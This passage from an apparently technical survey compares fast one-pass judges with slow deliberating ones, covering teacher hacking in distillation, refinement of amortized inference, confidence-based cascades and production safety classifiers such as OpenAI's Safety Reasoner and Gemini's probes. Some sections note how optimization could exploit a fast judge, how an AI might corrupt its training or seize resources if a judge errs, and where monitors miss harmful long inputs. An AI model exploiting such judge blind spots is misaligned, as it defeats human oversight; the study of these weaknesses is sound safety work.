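A student model can also exploit its teacher's errors through imitation alone, without any reward. *On Teacher Hacking in Language Model Distillation* (Tiapkin, Calandriello and colleagues, 2025) defines teacher hacking as training that brings a student closer to its teacher but farther from the truth. To measure this, the researchers used a 3-billion-parameter "oracle" that defined the truth, an 800-million-parameter teacher that learned from a limited set of the oracle's outputs, and a 250-million-parameter student that learned mainly from the teacher.

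In the news summarization experiment, the student made 50 training passes through a fixed set of the teacher's outputs. It kept getting closer to the teacher, even on new articles, so it was not simply overfitting. But its distance from the oracle first fell and then rose. A developer who checked only agreement with the teacher would have missed that rise.

The effect did not appear in the first one to three passes, and it disappeared when the teacher or student generated fresh outputs for every pass. With a fixed number of outputs, using more articles and fewer summaries of each also reduced it. For judges, this would favor training on verdicts from many different cases over training repeatedly on a few, but Tiapkin and colleagues studied generated text and did not train judges.

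Training on fresh outputs from the student doesn't always prevent the problem. In *Mismatch Matters*, Yu, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained a small student model on math problems by having a teacher assess each token of the student's own solutions. During training, the share of solutions in which the student got stuck repeating a phrase rose from 16.8% to 48.4%. After enough repetitions, the teacher also predicted another one, so the two models agreed almost perfectly on a worthless solution. Sixteen repetitions reduced the divergence between them by a factor of 63. The student was in effect producing atypical inputs on which its teacher gave no useful correction.

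### Low and high stakes

Whether such failures are tolerable depends on whether there is time to correct them. In the forum post *low stakes alignment*, Christiano calls a setting low-stakes if no small number of decisions matters much. Only average behavior counts, over a period much longer than it takes to collect new data and retrain. In such a setting, the system may handle new kinds of cases badly for a while, but retraining on them fixes the problem before the total harm grows large.

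More formally, let ρ be the most that a single decision can cost, k the number of decisions before retraining takes effect, and T the total number of decisions. Christiano's goal is for the total loss, compared with an aligned system, to stay within a constant multiple of

ρk√T.

The average loss per decision then shrinks in proportion to 1/√T, so a hundred times as many decisions reduce it to a tenth. The standard proof of this kind of bound requires a convex training problem, where every downhill path leads to the best solution. Neural networks don't meet this condition, but Christiano argues informally that a similar bound should hold for them.

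In a related calculation for reward models, Gao and colleagues used their formula to predict that the final gold score would rise by βd log m if developers divided the optimization into m rounds and trained a new reward model for each. They did not test this prediction. Both arguments also depend on someone supplying correct verdicts on the new cases. In the experiment by Liu and colleagues, retraining on the teacher's verdicts would probably not have helped, because the teacher itself gave the misleading outputs high scores.

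In a high-stakes setting, if a judge wrongly approves an action that lets an AI system corrupt its own training or seize resources, there may be no later chance to fix the judge. Even if the judge agrees with its slow teacher on 99.9% of cases, training may steer a model toward the remaining 0.1%. Christiano puts catastrophic errors in a separate part of the alignment problem, "handling catastrophes", which he does not know how to define as precisely. He also warns that a low-stakes setting can still be unsafe, because the situation can deteriorate through thousands of small decisions that people don't understand.

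The training experiments measure average scores on ordinary requests. They confirm that optimization can exploit a judge that does well on fixed tests, but the claim that a distilled judge would miss a rare, irreversible action has been argued but not tested. Testing it would require a set of simulated catastrophic actions, kept out of the judge's training, and a model optimized to get the judge to approve them.

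## Experiments on refining the fast answer

A developer who doubts a network's answer can use it as a starting point and improve it with further computation on the same input, instead of running the slow procedure from the beginning. Most experiments on this come from Bayesian inference, where a formula scores any proposed answer.

### Gradient steps from the network's output

The simplest method hands the encoder's output to an optimizer. Let λ stand for the means and variances that the encoder gives for one input, and L(λ) for the resulting ELBO. One refinement step is

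λ_new = λ + α∇L(λ),

where ∇L(λ) is the direction in which the bound rises fastest and α sets the step size. Suppose λ is a single mean, L(λ) = −90 − (λ − 2)²/2, and the encoder outputs 1. The gradient there is 2 − 1 = 1, so with α = 0.5 the first step moves the mean to 1.5 and the second to 1.75. The amortization gap falls from 0.5 nats to 0.125 and then to 0.03.

Krishnan, Liang and Hoffman (2017), in *On the challenges of learning with inference networks on sparse, high-dimensional data*, tested refinement on news articles represented as word counts. They measured perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely words the model is choosing among. With an ordinary trained model, 100 refinement steps per article lowered the upper bound on perplexity from 396 to 355, or by about 0.11 nats per word. When they also refined during training, so that the generator learned from the improved answers,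 the bound fell to 331.

Refinement tended to change the encoder's distribution more for articles with more rare words. Across 20,000 training articles from Wikipedia, the distance between the encoder's distribution and the refined one had a rank correlation of about 0.88 with the number of rare words (those found in less than 5% of articles). This is more direct evidence that rarity causes amortization error than the table-prediction experiments gave. It isn't conclusive, because longer articles contain more rare words and also determine the latent variable more precisely, so the same error in the mean produces a larger distance.

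Refinement makes training much slower. On a set of film ratings, Krishnan and colleagues needed 1.5 days to train with it and 8 hours without. Refining an ordinary model's output raised the share of a user's held-out films found among its top 50 recommendations from 47.5% to 48.4%. Giving the encoder inputs that put more weight on rarely watched films took much less computation and helped more, raising the share to 49.9% in a single pass. Using both changes, and refinement during training as well, raised it to 51.5%.

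Krishnan's encoder learns only from its own unrefined output. Kim, Wiseman and colleagues (2018), in *Semi-Amortized Variational Autoencoders*, trained it to produce outputs that refine well, by computing how the final bound depends on the starting point. For one step, the chain rule gives

dL/dλ_0 = (I + αH) dL/dλ_1,

where λ_0 is the encoder's output, λ_1 is the refined answer, I is the identity matrix and H contains the second derivatives of the bound at λ_0. The results below are upper bounds on −log p(x) in nats, so lower is better. Both refined versions use 20 steps.

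| Data | Encoder alone | Refined, encoder trained on its own output | Refined, encoder trained through the steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions and answers from Yahoo | 330.2 | 330.5 | 327.5 |
| Handwritten characters (OMNIGLOT) | 90.43 | 90.19 | 90.05 |
| Synthetic sequences, true generator | 21.77 | – | 20.13 |

The synthetic result is the clearest because the generator was fixed and only inference could improve. The true value was about 19.63, so refinement removed roughly three-quarters of the total inference gap. Twenty steps from a random start reached only 22.33, which was worse than the encoder alone.

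On the Yahoo text, most of the gain came from training a better generator. Optimizing each text for 40 steps from a random start lowered the ordinary model's perplexity only from 62.7 to 62.3, whereas the jointly trained model reached 62.0 with no refinement at test time and 60.4 with it. Running more steps than in training didn't improve the results further. Kim and colleagues also had to limit the size of the gradients, because otherwise the model came to rely on refinement and the encoder's initial answers were poor. A developer who plans to skip refinement on some inputs would need to watch for poor initial answers.

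### Learning how to update

The step size α in these methods is the same for every input. Marino, Yue and Mandt (2018), in *Iterative Amortized Inference*, replaced the fixed rule with a second network f, which takes the current answer and its gradient and outputs a new answer:

λ_new = f(∇L(λ), λ).

The same network runs at every step, so it has to learn to improve whatever answer it is given. On handwritten digits, it reached better answers in fewer steps than conventional optimizers. Its answers also stayed stable over hundreds of steps, although training had used only 16.

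Models trained with this method improved from 84.14 to 83.84 nats on the digits, from 5.823 to 5.64 bits per input dimension on color photographs, and from a perplexity of 323 to 285 on news articles. These figures estimate log p(x), which doesn't depend on the inference network's answer, so they measure how much the generator improved by learning from better inference, not how much of the amortization gap the updates removed. Marino and colleagues acknowledge that each answer takes more computation than an ordinary encoder's.

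### Reweighting the network's samples

Importance sampling leaves the network's distribution q unchanged and corrects the samples drawn from it. Each sample z gets the weight

w = p(x, z) / q(z).

The more often the network produces a value relative to its probability under the exact posterior, the less weight that value gets. As the number of samples grows, the weighted averages approach those of the exact posterior, if q gives nonzero probability everywhere the posterior does.

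The weights also reveal poor samples. The usual measure is the sample efficiency,

(sum of w)² / (n × sum of w²),

for n samples. If nine samples have weight 1 and a tenth has weight 11, the efficiency is 400/1,300, or 31%, so the ten samples are worth about three drawn from the true posterior.

*Neural Importance Sampling for Rapid and Reliable Gravitational-Wave Inference* (2022) applies this method to signals from collisions such as black hole mergers. A network proposes values for properties such as the masses, and a physical model of the waveform supplies the weights. The median efficiency was 10.9% with one waveform model and 4.4% with a slower one, so 100,000 proposals carried as much information as about 10,900 and 4,400 posterior samples, respectively. Standard software would have needed several months to analyze a single event with the slower model. The paper treats results with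 medium or high efficiency as trustworthy and flags those with low efficiency, so astronomers can see which events may have unreliable results.

This warning can fail when the network misses part of the posterior. Suppose the posterior has two equal peaks, and the network matches one perfectly but never samples from the other. All the weights are then equal and the efficiency is 100%, although half of the posterior is missing. Training can make this less likely by heavily penalizing the network when it gives low probability to the values that produced the data.

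In *Amortized Factor Inference Networks for Posterior Inference*, Ko and Domke (2026) trained their network in that way. The network takes both the data and a description of the statistical model as input, so it can serve many models. A single pass takes about 15 milliseconds. On 12 real datasets, reweighting up to 500 million samples took 2 to 10 seconds and gave more accurate posteriors than every competing method at the largest budget tested. But on synthetic problems with little data, a long run of MCMC was still more accurate.

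How well reweighting worked outside the training range depended on what had changed. The error below is a distance from a long MCMC reference.

| Test problems | Network alone | Reweighted | MCMC |
|---|---|---|---|
| More observations than in training | 0.027 | 0.0013 | 0.0025 (95 s) |
| More unknowns than in training | 0.031 | 0.024 (0.24 s) | 0.012 (308 s) |

Reweighting the network's samples removed about 95% of the error when there were more observations. With more unknowns, where the network's proposals were worst, it removed less than a quarter of the error and made the estimated covariances worse, presumably because a few samples carried most of the weight.

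Importance weights can also improve gradient refinement. Shu, Bui and colleagues (2019), in *Training Variational Autoencoders with Buffered Stochastic Variational Inference*, noted that every gradient step produces a distribution and a weighted sample, but earlier methods used only those from the last step. Averaging the weights from all the steps still gives a valid lower bound on log p(x), and generators trained on this average were consistently better.

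### A useful start outside the training range

A bad starting point could in principle trap an optimizer in a poor solution. *Amortized Set Prediction for Inverse IFS Reconstruction from Density Maps* (Yamaguti, 2026) tested this on fractals, images made by repeatedly applying a few shrinking transformations of the plane. Drawing a fractal from its transformations is easy, but finding transformations that reproduce a given image is hard. A network predicts the transformations in one pass. An optimizer then redraws the fractal, compares it with the image and adjusts the transformations.

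On fractals like those in training, 30 steps of refinement from the network's prediction reduced the average distance between the predicted and true shapes from 0.055 to 0.026. The best of four random starts reached 0.077 after 30 steps and 0.028 after 1,000. Starting from the prediction therefore saved time and led to better final solutions.

Yamaguti then tested the network on 101 fractals from another research group, most of which fell outside the training range in several ways. The raw predictions had an average error of 0.059, but 100 refinement steps, which took about a minute, reduced it to 0.0207. An optimizer that spends about an hour on each image averaged 0.0210. The optimizer was more accurate on 62 of the 101 fractals, even when the network's predictions were refined for 1,000 steps. Its average was no better because it sometimes failed badly, with 15 errors above 0.03.

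Starting from the network's prediction no longer helped when the fractals' geometry was new. With transformations that shrank the plane much less than any in training, 30 refinement steps gave 0.047 from the prediction and 0.048 from random starts. Random starts with twice the time reached 0.035.

Yamaguti also found that a more accurate fast answer can be a worse starting point for refinement. Before refinement, a network trained only to reproduce the images had an error of 0.034, compared with 0.055 for one trained on the true transformations. After 1,000 steps, the first network's error had fallen only to 0.030, while the second's had fallen to 0.019.

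### Adapting the encoder in one pass

The instance-adaptive autoencoders of Pollastro and colleagues reduce the gap without refinement steps. For each input x, a second network h changes the encoder's weights from φ to φ + h(x). Since h can output zero, the best adaptive encoder is at least as good as the original, but training may not find it.

On a synthetic problem with a known generator, adaptation raised the average ELBO from −7.83 to −6.36. Part of this gain came from having more weights. An ordinary encoder with the same number of weights, 68, reached −6.84, and matching the adaptive version took about 116 weights. The original encoder had only two hidden units, which left unusually large room for improvement. Adaptation also produced statistically significant gains on new images from three standard datasets. It is still a form of amortization, and unlike importance sampling, it provides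 no check on an individual answer.

### Finding something to refine a verdict against

All the refinement methods above depend on a score that can be computed for a proposed answer without knowing the right one. In Bayesian inference the score comes from the model's formula, and for fractals it comes from redrawing the image. A verdict that an answer is honest or harmless usually has no such score. A judge can output "acceptable" with a probability of 0.7, but there is no way to compute from the case alone whether 0.8 would be better.

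Tests and references are the best substitute where they exist. The one-pass judge JEV fell behind on tasks that required tracing what a program does, and running the code would give that result directly. A cited source can be used to check a factual claim in the same way. Although a failed test proves that something is wrong, an answer can pass and still have errors that the test didn't cover.

Refining an answer against an incomplete test can even make it worse. In one of Yamaguti's experiments, the optimizer started from the network's reconstructions of clothing images and adjusted them to cover the right areas, ignoring how dense those areas should be. The error in coverage fell from 0.109 to 0.045, but the error in density more than tripled, and the clothes collapsed into outlines. A judge that revises its verdict to satisfy a checklist could go wrong in the same way if the checklist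 omits something important.

Consistency can also be scored without knowing the correct answer. A judge can compare two answers in both orders and average the probabilities, which takes one extra pass and cancels any preference for the answer listed first. This would help even a slow judge like Branch-Solve-Merge, whose verdicts often depended on the order. But averaging doesn't correct a preference for the more elaborate answer that holds in both orders, just as sample efficiency doesn't reveal a peak that the network never proposes.

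### When a second look makes the answer worse

In self-critique, a model reviews its own answer and revises it, as in the first stage of Constitutional AI. The written principles come from outside, but the model that applies them is the one that made the mistake. Whether a second look helps on average depends on three numbers. If the first answer is right with probability a, and the review corrects a fraction f of wrong answers and spoils a fraction b of right ones, accuracy changes by

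(1 − a)f − ab.

In 2026, Wu, Zhang and colleagues built an 8-billion-parameter judge with a fast and a slow mode. On RM-Bench, the fast mode was right only 80% of the time. The slow mode corrected about 61% of the fast mode's errors but got wrong about 5% of the cases the fast mode had judged correctly, so accuracy rose by about 8 points. With the same two rates, the slow mode would bring no benefit at a fast accuracy of 92%, and at 95% it would lower accuracy by about 2 points. This calculation is only illustrative, because the slow mode judged each case without seeing the fast verdict, and both rates would change with the mix of cases.

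Zhang, Nie and colleagues found that longer reasoning led some small models to abandon right answers on very easy questions. Reviewing every case is therefore a poor policy for an already accurate judge, unless the review brings in new evidence or the system can pick out the doubtful cases.

Self-critique also does little to correct errors that the model makes consistently. In the reward-model experiment by Liu, Yu and colleagues, for example, the teacher had scored useless refusals highly and would probably have approved them if asked to critique them.

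### Repeating the layers

A network can also spend more computation on an input by running some of its layers several times before it answers, which adds consecutive steps without any written reasoning. In the cup game, for example, a network could combine neighboring moves in pairs, then combine the results in pairs, and so on, handling 128 moves in seven rounds. But the number of rounds has to grow with the length of the sequence. If it is fixed, the depth is still constant and the limits on a single pass still apply.

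In experiments by He, Fan and colleagues, small transformers with more layers could follow longer sequences. But each layer had its own weights, and repeating one layer may work less well.

GPT-6 Astra could follow more steps without written reasoning than GPT-5.6 Sol on the questions about chemical elements, though Astra's accuracy still fell with each added step. Astra reportedly repeats some of its computation, which may explain some of its lead, but the two models presumably also differ in training.

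Further layers can also undo a correct answer, as they did on the "forgotten" puzzles of the Leela chess network. Marino and colleagues' update network avoided this drift over hundreds of repetitions, but at every step it received a new gradient indicating how to improve the current answer. A judge that repeats its layers works only from its previous state, so an early error about the case can persist through every repetition.

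## Passing doubtful cases to slow deliberation

A system can also accept or reject the fast verdict without refining it. In a cascade, the fast judge decides every case, a rule accepts the verdicts that look reliable, and the slow judge decides the remaining cases from scratch. This is easier than refinement because the rule only has to find the doubtful verdicts, not improve them.

### The arithmetic of a cascade

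Let a be the share of cases the rule accepts, e_fast the fast judge's error rate on those cases, and e_slow the slow judge's error rate on the others. The total error rate is

a × e_fast + (1 − a) × e_slow.

Suppose the rule accepts the fast judge's verdicts in 700 of 1,000 cases, and 20 of those verdicts are wrong. The slow judge decides the other 300 cases and gets 30 wrong. The total error rate is 50 in 1,000, or 5%. The slow judge's error rate is 10%, compared with 2.9% on the accepted cases, but only because the rule sends it the hard cases.

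If a fast verdict costs 1 cent and a slow one 20 cents, a cascade that escalates 300 of 1,000 cases costs 1,000 × 1 + 300 × 20 = 7,000 cents, or $70. Using the slow judge for every case would cost $200. The cascade therefore costs 35% as much, which is the ratio of the two prices (5%) plus the share of cases escalated (30%). Even if the fast judge were free, the figure would still be 30%.

On the 300 escalated cases, the cascade gives the same verdicts as the slow judge alone, so any difference in accuracy comes from the other 700, where the fast judge makes 20 errors. The cascade is a percentage point worse than the slow judge if the slow judge would have made 10 errors on those 700, and a point better if it would have made 30. A cascade can therefore beat its slow judge only through accepted cases that the fast judge gets right and the slow judge would get wrong.

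The slow judge doesn't review accepted verdicts, so the 20 errors among them remain, and even a perfect slow judge would lower the total error rate only to 2%. A stricter rule for accepting verdicts would catch some of the 20, but it can't separate errors from correct verdicts if the fast judge is equally confident in both. A low overall error rate may also hide a high one on a rare kind of case.

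### A threshold with a guarantee

The simplest rule accepts a verdict if the judge's confidence is above a threshold. But a judge's probabilities can be badly overconfident. *Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2024) found that on a set of comparisons between chat answers, GPT-4's probabilities differed from its actual rate of agreement with people by about 22 percentage points on average.

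A method called simulated annotators reduced this error to 9.5 points. It shows the judge a few examples of one person's preferences before asking for a verdict, repeats this with examples from other people, and averages the resulting probabilities. If the verdict changes with the examples, the average confidence is low.

They then choose the threshold using a calibration set of about 500 cases that people have already judged. The user sets the highest acceptable rate of disagreement with people, say 10%. Starting from a very strict threshold, the procedure counts how many verdicts the judge would have issued and how many of them disagree with the human label. From these counts it calculates an upper bound on the true disagreement rate, at 90% confidence. It loosens the threshold step by step and stops before this bound exceeds the user's limit.

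Suppose a threshold accepts 200 calibration cases, with 12 disagreements. The observed rate is 6% and the upper bound is about 8.8%, so the threshold passes. A looser threshold accepts 300 cases, with 27 disagreements. The observed rate of 9% is still under the limit, but the upper bound of about 11.5% is over it, so the procedure keeps the stricter threshold. Jung and colleagues prove that a threshold chosen this way meets the user's limit with at least 90% probability.

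The researchers applied the method to a cascade of three models, from the small Mistral 7B through GPT-3.5 to GPT-4. If GPT-4 is not confident either, the cascade gives no verdict. On conversations from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots, GPT-4 alone agreed with people about 78% of the time. With a target of 85% agreement, the cascade decided 63% of cases and met the target in 91% of 1,000 random divisions of the data. When the researchers used GPT-4 alone and chose the threshold from the observed rate, without the upper bound, they met the target only 54% of the time.

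GPT-4 made only 17.5% of the cascade's decisions, but with five simulated annotators the cascade still cost 2.8 times as much as asking GPT-4 once about every case. With one simulated annotator, the cascade cost 34% less than GPT-4 and decided 61% of cases.

The guarantee depends on the calibration cases coming from the same population as the cases the judge evaluates later. If a kind of case on which the judge often errs becomes more common, the true disagreement rate can rise above the limit, and the old calibration set won't show it. Even when the guarantee holds, it limits only the average disagreement rate over accepted cases, so the rate for some kinds of case can be above the limit.

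To test one change of population, Jung and colleagues calibrated the cascade on answers from some chatbots and tested it on answers from others. It still met its target in more than 90% of runs, although it decided slightly fewer cases. This is encouraging, but the questions came from the same site, so the change was milder than the arrival of a new kind of harmful request.

### Checking whether the input is familiar

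Bayesian statisticians can check the input as well as the answer. In *Amortized Bayesian Workflow* (Li, Vehtari and colleagues, 2024), a network first produces samples from the posterior for each dataset in a single pass. The workflow then decides separately for each dataset how much more computation it needs:

1. It summarizes the dataset in a few numbers and measures how far they lie from the average training dataset, allowing for how much each number normally varies. If the distance is within the range of 95% of the training datasets, the workflow accepts the network's samples.
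2. If not, it reweights the samples by importance sampling and checks whether a few enormous weights dominate the result. If they don't, it accepts the reweighted samples.
3. For the remaining datasets, it runs MCMC, starting from the network's samples, and checks whether the chains agree.

The researchers tried this on four problems. The last two columns of the table compare the workflow's total running time, including training, with their estimate of how long it would take to run MCMC on every dataset.

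| Problem | Datasets | Accepted from the network | Accepted after reweighting | Accepted after MCMC | Unresolved | Workflow | MCMC for all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extreme values | 1,000 | 523 | 357 | 87 | 33 | 15 min | 85 min |
| Yes-or-no outcomes | 10,000 | 9,519 | 425 | 56 | 0 | 5 min | 688 min |
| Perception in mice | 8,526 | 7,213 | 1,215 | 69 | 29 | 37 min | 2,217 min |
| Human decisions | 15,000 | 13,498 | 827 | 554 | 121 | 659 min | 11,594 min |

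The researchers deliberately made the extreme-value test difficult by drawing its parameters from a distribution twice as wide as the one used in training, and almost half the datasets failed the first check. In the decision problem, only 4.5% of datasets reached MCMC, but they took 80% of the total time.

The distance check detects unfamiliar datasets, so it can flag good answers and miss bad ones. In the yes-or-no problem, every test dataset came from the training distribution. The check still flagged about 5% of them because of where the researchers had set the limit, though the network's samples for those datasets looked good. Missing a bad answer is more serious, because the workflow accepts it without further checks if the dataset looks ordinary. The accepted samples were somewhat less accurate than those from reweighting or MCMC, though still close to the reference on most datasets.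 The researchers suggest reweighting every dataset when accuracy matters most.

A fast judge could use a similar distance check alongside its confidence, because a network can be very confident on inputs far from its training data, as Mishra and colleagues' ten-means network was. But the later steps of the workflow rely on a formula that scores any proposed answer, and verdicts have no such formula.

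### Escalating from JEV to GPT-6

JEV, the commercial one-pass judge that matches GPT-6 Astra on some tasks and trails it on others, returns a probability for each verdict. Li and colleagues, who compared the two judges in 2026, also combined them in a cascade. JEV judges each pair of answers in both orders, and the cascade averages the probabilities. If the preferred answer's average is at least 0.9, the cascade keeps JEV's verdict. Otherwise, GPT-6 Astra judges the pair without access to JEV's verdict.

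They chose the threshold of 0.9 using 96 pairs and then tested it on 1,610 others. Later they ran the cascade on 570 pairs from two new sets, with a separate threshold for each. One set, PPE, contains correct and incorrect answers to questions in subjects such as math, science and coding. The other is a part of JudgeBench with answers from a different model.

| Test pairs | JEV alone | Cascade | GPT-6 alone | Escalated | Cost relative to GPT-6 |
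|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench (1,340) | 92.8% | 93.7% | 92.4% | 24.8% | 26.7% |
| JudgeBench (270) | 81.3% | 92.2% | 93.0% | 64.8% | 66.8% |
| Both (1,610) | 90.9% | 93.4% | 92.5% | 31.5% | 41.4% |
| PPE, new (400) | 78.2% | 88.2% | 88.2% | 67.8% | 69.3% |
| JudgeBench, new answers (170) | 70.9% | 94.7% | 94.7% | 89.4% | 91.0% |
| Both new sets (570) | 76.1% | 90.2% | 90.2% | 74.2% | 75.5% |

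On the 1,610 pairs, the cascade was 0.9 points more accurate than GPT-6 at 41% of its cost. It escalated 507 pairs to GPT-6, and these contained 85% of JEV's errors. The formula above then gives about 22 errors among the roughly 1,100 accepted pairs (2%) and about 84 among the escalated pairs (17%). Most of the cascade's errors are therefore GPT-6's, so a better slow judge would help more than a stricter threshold.

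The advantage over GPT-6 is 15 pairs, a gain of 17 on RewardBench less a loss of two on JudgeBench. Wrong labels may explain part of it. The people who reviewed disputed RewardBench pairs favored GPT-6 over JEV by a wider margin than the labels had, so on some of the accepted pairs where JEV scored better than GPT-6, it may have only matched a wrong label.

On the new sets, the cascade matched GPT-6 exactly, but it had to escalate 74% of the pairs and saved only a quarter of the cost. It took a median of 1.87 seconds per pair, barely less than the 1.91 for GPT-6 alone. A cascade should behave this way when its fast judge is weak. With the original threshold of 0.9, it would have cost 62% as much as GPT-6 and lost half a point of accuracy.

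Using JEV's confidence to choose which cases to send to GPT-6 worked better than choosing them at random. On a larger pool of 4,850 public test cases, the cascade with a confidence threshold of 0.9 was right 90.2% of the time. Spending the same amount on randomly chosen cases would have given 89.0%.

The threshold is easy to get wrong. With GPT-5.6 Sol as the slow judge, Li and colleagues used the same 96 pairs to choose a threshold of 0.7, and the cascade then lost 4.8 points on JudgeBench, which had supplied only 32 of them. They repeatedly simulated choosing a threshold from about 100 labeled pairs. When they accepted any threshold whose observed loss was within two points, the true loss exceeded two points about 45% of the time. This fell to about 5% when they required a pessimistic estimate of the loss to stay within two points, much as Jung and colleagues do, and to under 1% when they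 chose a separate threshold for each benchmark. They used this stricter method for the new sets.

### When confidence stops marking the errors

A cascade needs the fast judge to be less confident when it is wrong. One measure of this is the probability that a randomly chosen correct verdict has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. It is 0.5 if confidence is uninformative and 1 if confidence perfectly separates correct verdicts from wrong ones.

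On RM-Bench, Li and colleagues found that JEV scored 0.87 when the better answer was more elaborately written, 0.84 when both answers had the same style, and 0.76 when the worse answer was more elaborate. Among verdicts with a confidence of at least 0.9, JEV's error rate was 1.5% when the better answer was more elaborate and 7.9% when the worse one was. Thus, when style is misleading, JEV makes more errors and the cascade catches a smaller share of them.

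With a threshold of 0.9, the cascade scored 89.1% on these misleading pairs, slightly below GPT-6's 90.1%. Raising the threshold to 0.99 eliminated the difference but sent 76% of the pairs to GPT-6. JEV's confidence was least useful on general responses with no evidence to check them against. It scored 0.498 there, so no threshold could help.

All these figures come from fixed test sets. A model trained on a cascade's verdicts could learn to produce outputs that JEV overrates with high confidence, because the cascade doesn't pass those outputs to GPT-6.

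### When the slow judge makes the same mistakes

In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) also used JEV as the first stage of a cascade and found that the cascade saved money but hardly improved accuracy. They collected 5,003 ratings from benchmarks with human judgments of learner essays, chatbot conversations, chemistry answers and other texts. Each rating concerns one text and one criterion, such as the grammar of an essay. They compared JEV with three inexpensive reasoning models: GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash.

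In 27 comparisons of accuracy with other judges, JEV was significantly better four times and significantly worse four times, and the other judges cost 29 to 325 times as much. However, the other judges tended to make the same errors. Rao and Callison-Burch took the 12 errors in which JEV was most confident from each of seven sets of graded ratings, 84 in all. The other judges gave the same wrong rating in 242 of 252 verdicts, or 96%. If their errors had been independent of JEV's, the figure would have been about 50%. This baseline is based on how often each judge gave that wrong rating to other texts with the same criterion and the same human rating, so it already accounts for errors the judges make in general.

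The essays are an extreme example. People gave essays one of the top two grades 36% of the time, but JEV and the other judges each did so no more than about 4% of the time. Escalation can't correct this bias if the slow judge is equally harsh. JEV's confidence was also useless on the essays, scoring 0.49 on the measure above.

The researchers then simulated cascades from JEV to each of the other judges, choosing thresholds on half of the texts and testing them on the other half. At best, a cascade was 1.5 points more accurate than the best single judge for the same set of ratings, and on six of the nine sets the cascade was less accurate. Even with thresholds chosen on the test data, and with the other judges reasoning longer or reading all the criteria at once, no gain exceeded 2.7 points. However, on seven of the nine sets, a cascade matched the most accurate reasoning model at less than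 half its cost.

### Why the two studies differ

Both studies use JEV as the fast judge, so the difference must come from the tasks, the slow judges or the standard of comparison. The tasks seem to matter most. Many of Li and colleagues' pairs contain one answer that is objectively wrong, and a judge can discover this by working through the problem. On JudgeBench, GPT-6 correctly judged 60 of the 75 cases that JEV got wrong.

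Rao and Callison-Burch ask the judges for the rating that people gave. The correct grade for an essay depends on conventions the raters may have shared but the criteria don't state, and thinking longer about the essay won't reveal them. This is the missing-information problem from Margossian and Blei's theorem, except that here the slow judge lacks the information too. Rao and Callison-Burch suggest that unstated conventions may explain the judges' harshness but haven't tested this. Some of the labels were also doubtful. On the sets with several raters per text, 62 of JEV's 72 most confident errors were on texts whose raters disagreed.

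The slow judges also differed, since GPT-6 is much more expensive than the three models Rao and Callison-Burch mainly used, but this probably isn't the main reason. When they reran the test with a higher-priced model from each developer, these models still repeated 95% of JEV's most confident errors. Longer reasoning didn't help either, with 97% repeated. They did not test GPT-6 or any other top model.

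Rao and Callison-Burch also set a higher standard by comparing against the best single judge. Li and colleagues compare their cascade with GPT-6, which was not the most accurate judge in their own tests. On the 4,850 public cases, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 91.1% and GPT-6 scored 90.0%. A cascade from JEV to GPT-5.6 scored 91.2% at about a third of GPT-5.6's cost, a gain of 0.1 percentage points over the best single judge. The two studies disagree less than their headline results suggest, because the main benefit in both is lower cost.

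Neither study tests a cascade whose fast judge learned from its slow judge. In such a cascade, escalation replaces the student's verdict with the teacher's, so it can repair only the errors that distillation added, not those the student copied from the teacher. When the student outperforms its teacher, as in the Branch-Solve-Merge experiment, escalation could lower accuracy.

Perplexity's Decider, the second fast judge in Rao and Callison-Burch's study, comes closest to this case. Its training set includes an undisclosed number of synthetic examples labeled by GPT-5.6 Sol, which is from the same model family as one of the slow judges. The slow judges repeated 86.5% of Decider's most confident errors, compared with 48% expected by chance. The share was slightly higher for JEV, whose training data are secret, so the comparison doesn't show that shared training labels increase the overlap.

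### OpenAI's Safety Reasoner

AI developers already use cascades to detect harmful requests and outputs. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) describes an internal model called Safety Reasoner, which reads a written safety policy and reasons about whether content violates it. Running it on everything would be too slow and expensive, so for subjects such as biology and self-harm, small classifiers first select the relevant content for it to review. OpenAI sets these classifiers to miss as little as possible, so they also select much harmless content.

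Reasoning still takes a lot of computation, as much as 16% of the total in some recent launches, according to OpenAI. The company often starts with strict policies and heavy use of Safety Reasoner for a new model, then adjusts the policies as it learns more about the risks. In some cases Safety Reasoner runs in parallel with the conversation, so users don't have to wait and OpenAI can still intervene if it flags a problem.

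The gpt-oss-safeguard models, with 120 billion and 20 billion parameters, are open versions of the same idea. OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) tested models on classifying content under several policies at once, and counted an answer as correct only if every label was correct. Safety Reasoner scored 52.2%, the larger open model 46.3% and the general reasoning model GPT-5 Thinking 43.2%. Even the slow stage therefore makes many errors on difficult material, although accuracy on each individual policy is higher than these all-or-nothing scores.

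OpenAI also reports that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good labels can outperform gpt-oss-safeguard when it reasons directly from a policy, though OpenAI doesn't say by how much. This agrees with the comparisons of fast and reasoning judges, in which enough training data could make up for missing deliberation on many tasks. So the slow stage of a cascade isn't always the more accurate one. OpenAI recommends reasoning when a type of harm is new or changing, when the distinctions are subtle, or when there are too few examples to train a classifier. It suggests that a dedicated classifier may be worth training for more complex risks.

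### Google DeepMind's probes

A language model already computes many internal numbers, called activations, for every token it reads. A probe is a small classifier that takes these activations as input, so it adds almost no computation. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Google has used this work in the public versions of Gemini.

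Kramár and colleagues' cascade treats a request as harmless if the probe's score is below a lower threshold and as harmful if it is above an upper one. It sends requests that score in between to Gemini 2.5 Flash, a general language model prompted with a description of what to look for. Passing about 8% of requests to Flash gave a lower error than either the probe or Flash achieved alone. They also report a cascade that beat Flash at about one-fiftieth of its cost. The uncertainty is wide, though, and they warn against drawing strong conclusions from the ranking of the better methods.

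Choosing a slower or more expensive model for the second stage didn't help. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave worse results than Flash at every cost level, even though the researchers ignored the cost of Pro's reasoning tokens.

The fast stage failed badly on long inputs. The researchers trained most of the probes on short requests and tested them on inputs that averaged over 900,000 tokens, mostly code.

| Classifier | Harmful requests missed in long inputs | Overall error |
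|---|---|---|
| Probe that averages over all tokens | 99.1% | 6.18% |
| Probe that learns which tokens to weight | 87.9% | 3.53% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 55.4% | 3.71% |
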